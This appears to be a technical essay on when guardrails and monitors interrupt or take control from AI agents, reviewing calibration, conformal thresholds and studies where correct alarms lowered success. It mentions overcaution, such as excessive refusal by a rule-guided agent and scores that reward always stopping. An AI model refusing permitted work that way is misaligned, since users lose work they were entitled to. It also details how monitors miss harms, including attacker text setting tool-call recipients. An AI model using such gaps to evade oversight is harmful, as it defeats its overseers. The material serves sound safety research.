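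| Probability calibration | Correct the scores to match observed frequencies, then apply the cost rule | The data contain enough harm at each score |
| Conformal methods | Pick the value that would have kept errors within a limit on held-out data | Held-out cases and new cases are interchangeable |

Tuning is the easiest way to set the threshold, but the result is only as good as the validation score used. A score that gives full marks for every stop, like the safety score in the quitting experiments of Bonagiri and colleagues, favors a threshold at which the agent always stops. The next section describes a threshold sweep for models that predict failure.

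A threshold of zero, which ReGuard uses, needs no tuning if the safety value is accurate. But the safety value that Pandya and colleagues trained overestimated the agent's ability to recover. A designer can require a positive margin instead, but then needs another way to choose its size. A threshold of zero also ignores the downsides of using the fallback.

A budget starts from the user's patience, as with the rate of requests that supervisors choose in ThriftyDAgger, the robot system of Hoque and colleagues. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies budgets for language-model agents. It caps the number of questions in a run and, within the cap, aims to maximize

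U = R − λA.

R is the task reward, and A is the burden on the user's attention, which is higher for demanding or poorly justified questions. The weight λ is the reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that burden, so it plays much the same role as c in the cost rule.

An agent with a capped number of questions can use them all before it reaches a dangerous action. If it has two questions for a 200-call task, it might use both on file names and have none left when it is about to delete the directory. The budget in *Ask Less, Ask Better* covers discretionary questions, and a designer could require confirmation for deletions without counting it against that budget. ThriftyDAgger limits the average rate of requests across runs, so a dangerous run can exceed that average.

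### Probability calibration

The cost rule works only if q is a real probability, and the raw output of a safety model usually isn't. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the danger of each tap and swipe that a phone agent proposes. Harmful actions are rare, so they built a training set that was about half harmful examples. If only 1 percent of the actions proposed in actual use are harmful, a raw score of 0.5 from such a model means about a 1 percent chance of harm.

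Calibration corrects this using held-out data. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits a curve that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. Its only constraint is that a higher score never maps to a lower frequency.

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate doesn't determine the false-alarm rate, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator*. For example, a switch with perfectly calibrated estimates might stop 1,000 proposals that each have a danger of 10 percent, of which 900 are safe. Its false-alarm rate is 9 percent if it lets 9,000 other safe proposals through, but 47 percent if it lets only 1,000 through.

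Good calibration on single steps is also not enough to estimate the risk of a whole run. If each step in a ten-step run has a 5 percent chance of harm, about 40 percent of runs contain at least one harm when the harms are independent, but only 5 percent do when they all fall in the same few runs. Lin and colleagues tested four models on real tasks of up to 50 steps and found that errors within a run are linked. An agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs, when an agent may have the most work to lose.

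### Conformal methods

Conformal methods replace the search for a true probability with a limit on how often the system errs. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced them for robots whose plans come from a language model. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
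2. The model gives a confidence for each option.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from about 400 example situations in which a person has marked the correct option. For each one, the program computes 1 minus the model's confidence in that option. For a target of 85 percent, it takes the 341st smallest result. If that value is 0.9, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.1. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave might give 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one, so it keeps both and asks which one to use.

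The guarantee holds if the new situation is drawn in the same way as the 400 examples, because it is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the sorted list. The chance that it lands in the first 341 is 341/401, or 85 percent, and in those cases the robot keeps the correct option. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter threshold than this to allow for an unlucky set of examples.

This holds however unreliable the model's confidence is, because a worse model asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of cases with PaLM-2L and 86 percent with GPT-3.5, which favored certain answer letters. Both met the target for choosing the right plan. In a sorting task with several steps, where the target was 75 percent success, a robot arm asked for help in 92 percent of runs and reached 74 percent success, compared with 38 percent without help.

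KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it doesn't hold for a user who approves requests by reflex. It also concerns ambiguity more than danger. If the model is confidently wrong about a deletion, only one option remains, so the agent doesn't request help.

*CORA* applies a related method, conformal risk control, to harm itself. Given n held-out proposals labeled harmful or harmless, the program picks the highest threshold τ for which

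(H(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where H(τ) is the number of harmful proposals that score at or below τ and would therefore go ahead, and α is the harm budget. With 999 proposals and a budget of 1 percent, at most nine harmful ones may get through. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the next proposal is harmful too. When a proposal scores above τ, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or abort.

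A threshold τ chosen for one setup can produce very different switching behavior in another. In one ablation with a budget of 5 percent, the program chose a threshold of 0.952 when the safety model received the user's goal separately from untrusted text on the screen, and 0.378 when it did not.

### How errors add up over a run

A rate that looks negligible for one call can be large for a whole task. Auto mode's false-alarm rate in Anthropic's test was 0.4 percent per call. Over 200 independent calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is

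1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55 percent.

Reducing the share of runs with a false alarm to 5 percent would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.026 percent per call. Real false alarms probably cluster, since a command that triggers one may come up again. If they came in groups of four at the same overall rate, only about 18 percent of runs would have any, but those runs would be much more frustrating.

Missed dangers add up in the same way. Suppose each of 200 actions has a danger of 0.05 percent, just below the attentive administrator's threshold for asking. The switch never fires, yet the run has a 9.5 percent chance of ending in a $10,000 loss. The expected loss is about $950, while not starting the task would have cost $50. A switch that evaluates each action separately can't catch this, however well its threshold is set.

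One remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. Sadhuka and colleagues use a verifier, a model that scores each step of a run, to try to stop runs that will fail without stopping too many that would succeed. For each successful run in a calibration set, they record the most alarming value at any step. If only 5 percent of these values exceed the threshold, it will stop about 5 percent of successful runs, no matter how many steps each one has. They set the threshold somewhat higher than this to allow for chance in the calibration set.

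E-valuator also improves the score. It compares how typical the verifier's scores so far are of failing runs and of successful ones, so weak evidence from several steps can add up. The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, when at most 40 percent of successful runs may be stopped.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
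| Raw verifier score, fixed threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score, threshold from run maximums | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The run-level threshold kept both lower methods within the limit, and the better score let E-valuator catch twice as many failures. But a limit of 40 percent is far looser than most users would accept, and the tests covered mathematics and question answering, where a failure means a wrong answer rather than a deleted database. Tighter limits also need more data. To be 95 percent sure of stopping no more than 1 percent of successful runs, a designer needs at least 299 successful runs for calibration. With fewer, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never stops a run.

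### Dependent steps and rare harms

Conformal guarantees require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Steps within a run violate this because they share a user, a task and a set of files, and each action changes what the agent sees next. A thousand steps from 20 runs may contain little more information than 20 independent examples.

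Ren and colleagues deal with this by treating the whole run as one case. The run's score is the model's lowest confidence in the correct option at any step, and the resulting threshold applies at every step. Steps within a run may then depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable. Feng and colleagues take a weaker precaution. They keep all the steps of a run in the same portion of the data, so that near-copies of test cases don't leak into calibration, but they still treat each step as a separate case.

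Runs may not be exchangeable either, because users install new apps and developers replace models. *CORA* can give more weight to calibration data from the apps a user opens, but Feng and colleagues don't claim this restores the exact guarantee. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over many calibration sets. In one ablation with a budget of 5 percent, 5.67 percent of proposals were harmful and went ahead.

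Another problem is that when harms are rare, a switch can meet the budget without ever firing. The budget in *CORA* limits the share of all proposals that are both harmful and executed, so if only 0.5 percent of proposals are harmful, executing all of them meets a budget of 1 percent. Similarly, in the paper's test on 150 harmful phone tasks, the harm rate was under 5 percent both with CORA (4.4 percent) and without it (3.6 percent for AutoGLM, the phone agent on which CORA is built). CORA was much better at intervening on the right actions, with an F1 score (which combines missed dangers and false alarms) of 85 percent against 40, but the harm budget doesn't measure that.

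An average can also hide the most damaging errors. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and the body of an email. An attacker's text may reasonably influence a summary in the body but should never set the recipient. Fields that name a target, such as a recipient or an account, make up about 12 percent of all fields. If all the violations fall in those fields, a 1 percent budget across all fields allows about 1/0.12 ≈ 8 percent of target fields to be violated. In one test with a 10 percent budget, only 2.9 percent of all fields were violated, but these included every target field under attack.

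Rahman and colleagues therefore give each type of field its own threshold. The smallest budget that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1), because the formula adds 1 to the count of harms even when there are none. With 145 to 531 target fields per model, the method could support a budget of 1 percent. Credentials such as passwords appeared at most 22 times in any calibration set, too few to support a budget below about 4 percent, so the method pools them with other high-risk fields.

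The separate thresholds kept violations in target fields to 0.3 percent or less, but they also blocked so much harmless work that utility was only 9 to 15 percent. Methods with a single threshold reached up to 43 percent utility but exceeded the budget. These figures come from a detector that had access to the attacker's goal, which a deployed detector would not have.

The same arithmetic applies to deletions of irreplaceable data. A company with only 20 recorded cases can't use them to show that a threshold misses at most 1 percent of such deletions, so it would be safer to require the agent to ask every time before deleting data.

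### DreamGuard: pass, hold or block

*DreamGuard*, from August 2026, describes a switch with two thresholds. Before each action, a small neural network updates a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts the summary after the action. From this prediction, the network computes one score for immediate hazard and another for whether the run is heading toward a hazard. In training, the target for the second score is 1 at the hazardous action and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at earlier steps.

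Single values of the second score are noisy, so the program keeps a slowly fading average and an average over the last few steps. It combines both with the immediate-hazard score h:

S = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − m)(1 − r)

Here m is the fading average and r the recent one, and the formula leaves out the weights that the program applies to each. With h = 0.2, m = 0.3 and r = 0.4, S is 0.66, so three modest warnings add up to a strong one. The decision is then:

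- **Block** if h reaches the block threshold.
- **Hold** if S reaches the hold threshold.
- **Pass** otherwise.

A hold interrupts the agent for a cautious response, such as asking the user a question. The two levels resemble the cost rule's separate thresholds for asking and aborting, but they come from limits on false alarms rather than from costs.

To calibrate the hold threshold, the program takes the highest S in each safe run and sorts these maximums. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th smallest. The program sets the block threshold from h in the same way, with a stricter target. Because the calibration uses run maximums, the target applies to whole runs and already accounts for how false alarms compound within a run. The calibration doesn't limit missed dangers, since it uses only safe runs. If there are too few runs for the target, the program uses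 the highest maximum as the threshold. The switch still works, but the false-alarm target is no longer guaranteed.

The researchers calibrated both thresholds on SafetyDrift, a set of runs in which risk builds up gradually, and reused them on three other tests.

| Test | Unsafe runs interrupted | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
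| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The false-alarm rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, which is expected when the new runs aren't exchangeable with the calibration runs. The SafetyDrift rate of 3.7 percent is uncertain, since it probably means one false alarm in 27 safe runs. Every rate in that column of the paper's results is a multiple of 1/27. The paper recommends recalibrating with a little data from wherever the guardrail will run.

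DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of unsafe SafetyDrift runs, with an average lead of 3.6 steps. This measure is generous, because interrupting every run at its first step would score 100 percent. On ASSE-Security, which has more sudden hazards, the figure was 34.8 percent. Removing the score for approaching hazards lowered it to 25.8 percent and raised false alarms from 9.8 to 24.9 percent, although DreamGuard then interrupted slightly more of the unsafe runs.

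The paper's example of gradual risk is less convincing. An agent has to update a vulnerable software package. Over seven harmless steps, S rises to 0.34 and then falls to 0.007. It jumps to 0.92 when the agent contacts an outside website. In this run, DreamGuard reacted to a single action, and no risk visibly accumulated beforehand.

In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard's safety rate was 73 percent on 48 unsafe tasks, compared with 19 percent without a guardrail. The agent completed 90 percent of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 94 percent without a guardrail. The next-safest guardrail, TS-Guard, matched DreamGuard on the harmless tasks and kept the agent safe on only three fewer unsafe tasks. For this test, the researchers set the false-alarm target at 60 percent of safe runs, which is too loose to give users useful assurance, even though the agent did far better than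 that on the harmless tasks.

### Returning control

A switch also needs a rule for ending the fallback. If it uses the same threshold in both directions, control can switch repeatedly when the danger estimate hovers near that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and estimates of 0.18, 0.21, 0.19, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.09, control switches four times. If the fallback keeps control until the estimate drops below 0.1, control switches twice. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

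The cost rule gives a rough size for the gap between the two thresholds, which should be wider when handovers are more disruptive. If each change of control costs k, then, looking one step ahead, the fallback should take over when q > (c + k)/(ρL) and hand back control when q < (c − k)/(ρL). For example, if a person steers the agent at a cost of $5 per step and prevents 80 percent of a $10,000 loss, and each change of control costs $3, the person should take over when q is above 0.1 percent and hand back control when it is below 0.025 percent.

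Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *LazyDAgger*, using robots that learn from a human supervisor. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, gives the supervisor control whenever a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's, and returns control to the robot as soon as the classifier no longer predicts this. LazyDAgger waits until the two actions are actually close, which it can check while the supervisor is acting. It also requires a smaller difference to return control to the robot than to give it to the supervisor.

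Each intervention requires two changes of control, one to the supervisor and one back. If each change takes as long as five actions, ten interventions of two actions each take 120 units of the supervisor's time, while two interventions of ten actions each take 40. Across three simulated tasks, LazyDAgger needed 60 percent fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger and learned the tasks at least as well, but in a simulated fabric-smoothing task it needed more human actions in total. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions to expose the robot to more situations, so the return rule may not account for all of its gains in learning.

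A language-model agent's return should depend on new facts, such as the administrator's answer or a check that a saved copy can be restored. A lower return threshold is not enough by itself, because waiting doesn't make a blocked deletion any safer.

The averages in a running score such as DreamGuard's S stay high for a while after the user has resolved the danger. Unless the program resets them, the next harmless action may trigger another hold. The published procedure ends at the first hold or block, so it doesn't specify how DreamGuard should resume a run.

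## When a correct alarm still makes the outcome worse

A threshold determines when the fallback takes over, but the outcome also depends on how the agent responds to the interruption. In February 2026, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues reported on a critic that predicted very accurately which agent runs would fail. They let it interrupt the agents, and on two of three benchmarks the interruptions never improved the success rate and sometimes cut it by more than half.

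### Recovery and disruption

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of runs that fail without any intervention. The recovery rate r is the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate d is the share of the successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

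This is positive only if

p > d / (r + d).

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. An agent that fails less often than this does better without the intervention.

Without interventions, the agent Qwen3-8B answered 58 of 100 questions correctly and failed 42 in one pass. Interventions rescued 7 of the failures and ruined 11 of the successes, for a recovery rate of 17 percent (7/42) and a disruption rate of 19 percent (11/58). The two rates are close, but the agent had more successes to lose than failures to rescue. At these rates, interventions would break even if the agent failed 53 percent of the questions. It failed only 42 percent, so they lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points.

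Both rates depend on the critic and on the agent. The disruption rate is the share of runs that would have succeeded but that the critic interrupts, multiplied by the share of those interrupted runs that then fail. A more accurate critic interrupts fewer of these runs but doesn't change how often the interrupted ones fail.

### What happened to three agents

The critic was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it gave a random failing case a higher score than a random successful one 94 percent of the time. Versions with 14 billion parameters were no more accurate. When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.6, the program either rolled the agent back to before the flagged step or added a warning that the action might lead to failure.

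The researchers tested three agents on up to three benchmarks: HotpotQA (100 tasks), whose questions require combining several facts; GAIA (30 tasks), which tests AI assistants on research tasks; and ALFWorld (202 tasks), a text simulation of household chores. They ran each task three times. The table shows success rates with a critic whose scores they had calibrated.

| Agent | Benchmark | No intervention | Rollback | Warning |
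|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | HotpotQA | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | HotpotQA | 64.0% | 38.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | GAIA | 18.9% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | GAIA | 34.4% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | GAIA | 46.7% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 5.8% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | ALFWorld | 14.7% | 15.0% | – |

With rollback, MiniMax lost 26 points on HotpotQA and 30 on GAIA. With warnings triggered by uncalibrated scores, it lost 34 points on GAIA. The largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld with the same kind of warning. GAIA has so few tasks that only MiniMax's losses there are clearly larger than chance.

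MiniMax did so badly because it used up its steps in repeated rollbacks, which raised the share of its HotpotQA runs that ended without any answer from 3 to 46 percent. The number of interruptions doesn't explain the result. With uncalibrated scores, GLM received almost as many per task as MiniMax (2.5, compared with 2.8), yet rollback left GLM's HotpotQA score unchanged.

Vasudev and colleagues also pooled each agent's recoveries and disruptions, but those counts don't fit the success rates, which are the safer evidence. For GLM, they report 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions across HotpotQA and GAIA. That would be a clear net gain, but no intervention raised GLM's success rate on either benchmark.

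### Thresholds and first steps

A badly chosen threshold could have caused the losses, so the researchers tried six values with Qwen on HotpotQA. Success ranged from 43 percent at a threshold of 0.5 to 54 percent at 0.7, below the 57 percent Qwen scored without interventions. The 3-point gap at the best setting could be due to chance, so the results are stronger evidence that tuning the threshold brought no gain than that every setting did harm.

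The critic was also barely better than random interruptions. In this comparison, it scored 51 percent at a threshold of 0.6, while interrupting equally often at random steps scored 49 percent. Waiting until after step 5 scored 53 percent.

Nearly all the damage on HotpotQA came from interventions at the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly immediately. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, but the critic interrupted it, so it started a search, which triggered another interruption. After 18 steps it had still not answered. In another run, the agent replaced the correct year, 1974, with 2004 after three interruptions.

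Preventing interventions during the first two steps recovered 2 to 3 points. But late interventions may also do some harm, since a rule that allowed them only after step 5 still scored 4 points below the baseline. On ALFWorld, where the agent needs many steps and usually fails, waiting removed the benefit of intervening. Late warnings left Qwen's success rate at 5.8 percent, the same as with no warnings, and late rollbacks lowered it to 4.3 percent.

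A grace period is also risky for an agent that can do permanent damage. If the first command it proposes is `rm -rf` on the customer records, the switch must be able to stop that command. A designer could delay interventions that only question the agent's approach and still check irreversible actions from the start.

*AgentTether* (2026) describes other ways to prevent repeated interruptions. Its monitor averages recent scores so that one exploratory step doesn't trigger an intervention. It intervenes only when there is specific evidence of a problem, such as a loop or an unexpected destructive action. It also leaves a gap between interventions and uses the least disruptive response available.

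### The limit with perfect prediction

A perfect critic would interrupt only runs that were going to fail, so the disruption rate would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this limit for rollback on HotpotQA by counting interventions only in runs that had failed without them. They compared it with using the computing power to run the task twice and keep the better result.

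| Agent | No intervention | Rollback with perfect prediction | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect prediction of failure would add only 4 to 8 points, because rollback rescued fewer than one in five failing runs. Choosing the better of two runs would add 7 to 11 points, although this also assumes a perfect judge. Choosing between runs works for questions, where a wrong first answer does no harm, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of the records can't discard that run and keep the other.

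### The ALFWorld pilot

Since r and d vary so much, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them in a pilot of about 50 tasks, with and without the intervention. In their ALFWorld pilot, the agent failed 89 percent of the time, the recovery rate was 12 percent and the disruption rate was 56 percent. The break-even failure rate was therefore

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82 percent,

and the predicted change was

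0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045,

a gain of 4.5 points. The intervention ruined more than half of the successful runs, but there were few of them to ruin.

The full test confirmed the direction of the predicted effect but not its size. Calibrated rollback, the method recommended for pilots, gained 1.1 points for Qwen and 0.3 for GLM. At a failure rate of 89 percent, 50 runs include only five or six successes, far too few to measure the disruption rate d well. A pilot this small can reveal a large loss but can't reliably confirm a small gain. If the true disruption rate were 90 percent, for example, the predicted gain would shrink to less than 1 point.

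Pilot results also may not carry over to other work. Even when an agent fails often, intervening helps only if it can turn some of those failures into successes. When Qwen had to write software fixes in a single attempt, it failed 90 percent of the time, and neither rollback nor warnings helped.

### Predicting whether the intervention will help

As Lin and colleagues argued, a monitor should also estimate whether acting differently would change the outcome. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this by replaying ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and trying three options: letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among situations with a predicted failure risk above 70 percent, handing over was best in 46 percent and quitting in 48 percent. These two kinds of situation were mixed together along the risk scale, so no risk threshold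 could separate them.

Calibration can't solve this, because it changes the danger estimates without changing how situations rank. The cost rule for a single step is missing ρ, the share of harm that the fallback prevents, which also has to depend on the situation.

The researchers then trained the same model on the same inputs to predict the value of a handover instead of the risk of failure. Its regret, the average value lost by not choosing the best option, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, they compared a controller trained on the results of handovers with one that reacted to predicted failure. GPT-5.4 took over when called.

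| Rule | Runs handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure is likely | 48% | 37% |
| Use the controller trained on handover results | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The gains were much smaller on mathematics and question answering, where the intervention was only a second check by the same model. Zhang and colleagues penalized a failure as much as they rewarded a success, and by that measure the better controller scored only slightly higher than quitting every task at the start, even on ALFWorld. The training also requires an environment that researchers can replay to see what each option would have led to.

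*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) applies a similar idea to written advice by training a critic on the outcomes of the runs that follow its comments. The agent stays unchanged. In one version, the agent decides when to call the critic, which avoids some needless interruptions but has the same weakness as optional safety instructions.

The same trade-off applies to robots. In *ACRO* (2026), a robot rewound at fixed intervals succeeded in 59.5 percent of 600 trials, compared with 60.7 percent without rewinds. Using a critic to decide when and how far to rewind completed more tasks with a similar number of rewinds, so good timing made a difference here, unlike on HotpotQA.

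### Making interruptions less disruptive

One way to lower the disruption rate is to give the agent a good second attempt. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor to stop coding agents that were likely to fail. The monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps. After an alarm, the same coding model starts again without the old conversation, but it can inspect the earlier attempt's code edits and choose whether to apply them.

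When the monitor was set to stop a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, restarting with the old edits raised the success rate of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6 to 71.8 percent. Restarting without them reached only 66.8 percent. Most of the wrongly stopped runs presumably succeeded on the second attempt, so a false alarm wasted computing time more often than it made the task fail. Restarting works because each attempt starts from a clean copy of the code. Wang and colleagues also found that written feedback that improved a weak coding agent made a strong one worse, as expected from the break-even rate.

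A better critic can also help. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested critics that reviewed each action of a customer-service agent whose average success rate was 31.7 percent. With large general-purpose models as critics, the rate fell to between 17.9 and 24.1 percent. One of them, GPT-4.1, objected to about two thirds of the correct actions. Small critics trained for the job objected to 15 to 18 percent of them and barely changed the average success rate. But they made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts from 11.5 percent to between 15.9 and 19.5 percent.

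Saeidi and colleagues also trained agents on successful runs that included a critic's comments. These agents stuck to a criticized action about half as often as untrained ones. Adding a critic to the larger trained agent raised its success rate from 9.5 to 20.5 percent on airline tasks but lowered it from 37.5 to 32.5 percent on telehealth tasks, though there were only 20 of these. An agent that accepts criticism more readily may also act on more false alarms.

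*RIPPLE*, which trains a coding agent to correct its own mistakes, provides the clearest evidence that training can reduce disruption. It reports repairs and damage as shares of all tasks, which we can convert into recovery and disruption rates because the untrained agent solved 50.8 percent of the tasks.

| Change to the agent | Repaired, share of all tasks | Damaged, share of all tasks | r | d | Break-even failure rate |
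|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer runs, no reflection | 4.4% | 3.5% | 9% | 7% | 44% |
| Prompts to reflect at intervals | 6.6% | 4.8% | 13% | 9% | 41% |
| RIPPLE training | 8.8% | 2.3% | 18% | 5% | 20% |

The first row shows that some tasks switch between failure and success from run to run by chance, even when nobody criticizes the agent. If an intervention had no effect, these switches alone would make the calculated break-even rate equal to the agent's current failure rate. A pilot should therefore also compare two sets of runs without the intervention.

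When nothing had gone wrong, the trained agent stopped to reflect 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for the agent prompted to reflect at intervals. Recovery also depended on the content and timing of the critique. In matched tests, the agent recovered in 63 percent of cases with its own critique, 40 percent without it and 26 percent with a fluent but misdirected one. Delaying the correct critique by five turns reduced recovery to 46 percent.

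Agents also have trouble with interruptions from users. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request midway. Even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions. A fallback that asks the user a question can therefore fail even when the user answers clearly, if the agent doesn't update its plan.

### When averted harm outweighs lost successes

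Vasudev and colleagues measured failed tasks rather than harm, which is the main objection to using their results as a guide to safety. In their formula, a wrong answer about a film star counts as much as a deleted database. An intervention that stops the deletion gets no credit unless the agent then completes its task.

*OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, reports a small result in which its guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that would have succeeded. The number of safe successes stayed the same, but unsafe runs fell by two.

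Sometimes safety and success improve together. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave a coding agent rules learned from past failures and tested it on 100 tasks, each with a planted problem such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The share of runs with improper actions fell from 69.0 to 26.7 percent, and the share of successful runs rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent. Dai and Wang name excessive refusal as the main drawback. Like the quitting experiments, this test doesn't measure how much the rules would disrupt ordinary work.

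To include harm in the formula, let V be the value of a completed task and L the loss when a run does harm. Without the intervention, a share h of runs does harm. The intervention prevents a share ρ of that harm, but it causes harm in a share g of the runs that would have been harmless. The average change in value per run is then

V · [p·r − (1 − p)·d] + L · [h·ρ − (1 − h)·g].

Suppose an agent that cleans up servers fails 20 percent of its tasks, and an intervention has a recovery rate of 10 percent and a disruption rate of 15 percent. The intervention lowers the success rate by 10 points, which costs $5 per run if a completed task is worth $50. Suppose also that one run in 1,000 would delete irreplaceable records worth $10,000, and that the intervention prevents 80 percent of these deletions. The table shows how the size of the harm affects whether the intervention is worthwhile.

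| Situation | Lost work per run | Harm averted per run | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records have no other copy | −$5 | $8 | +$3 |
| A saved copy reduces the loss to $20 | −$5 | $0.02 | −$4.98 |
| No other copy, and the intervention causes equal harm in 0.05% of other runs | −$5 | $3 | −$2 |

If the intervention adds no harm, it pays off once the loss exceeds $6,250. By the same reasoning, even MiniMax's 26-point drop could be acceptable. It would cost $13 per run, which is worthwhile if more than about one run in 600 would otherwise destroy the records. This assumes that the intervention prevents 80 percent of the deletions, and experiments on question answering provide no evidence about that. The last row of the table is also a realistic concern, because interrupting a database migration can leave it half finished.

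A 50-task pilot can't measure such rare harm. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, there is only a 5 percent chance of seeing a harmful run in 50. Designers can stage dangerous situations to measure ρ, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts, but they need incident records or expert judgment to estimate h.

A large loss from harm also doesn't justify every intervention that reduces the harm, because a narrower intervention may protect equally well. Suppose the switch fires only on irreversible deletions, rescues no failing tasks, and ruins 1 percent of successful ones. The lost work then falls from $5 to $0.40 per run. If the switch still stops 80 percent of the harmful deletions, the net benefit rises from $3 to $7.60 per run.
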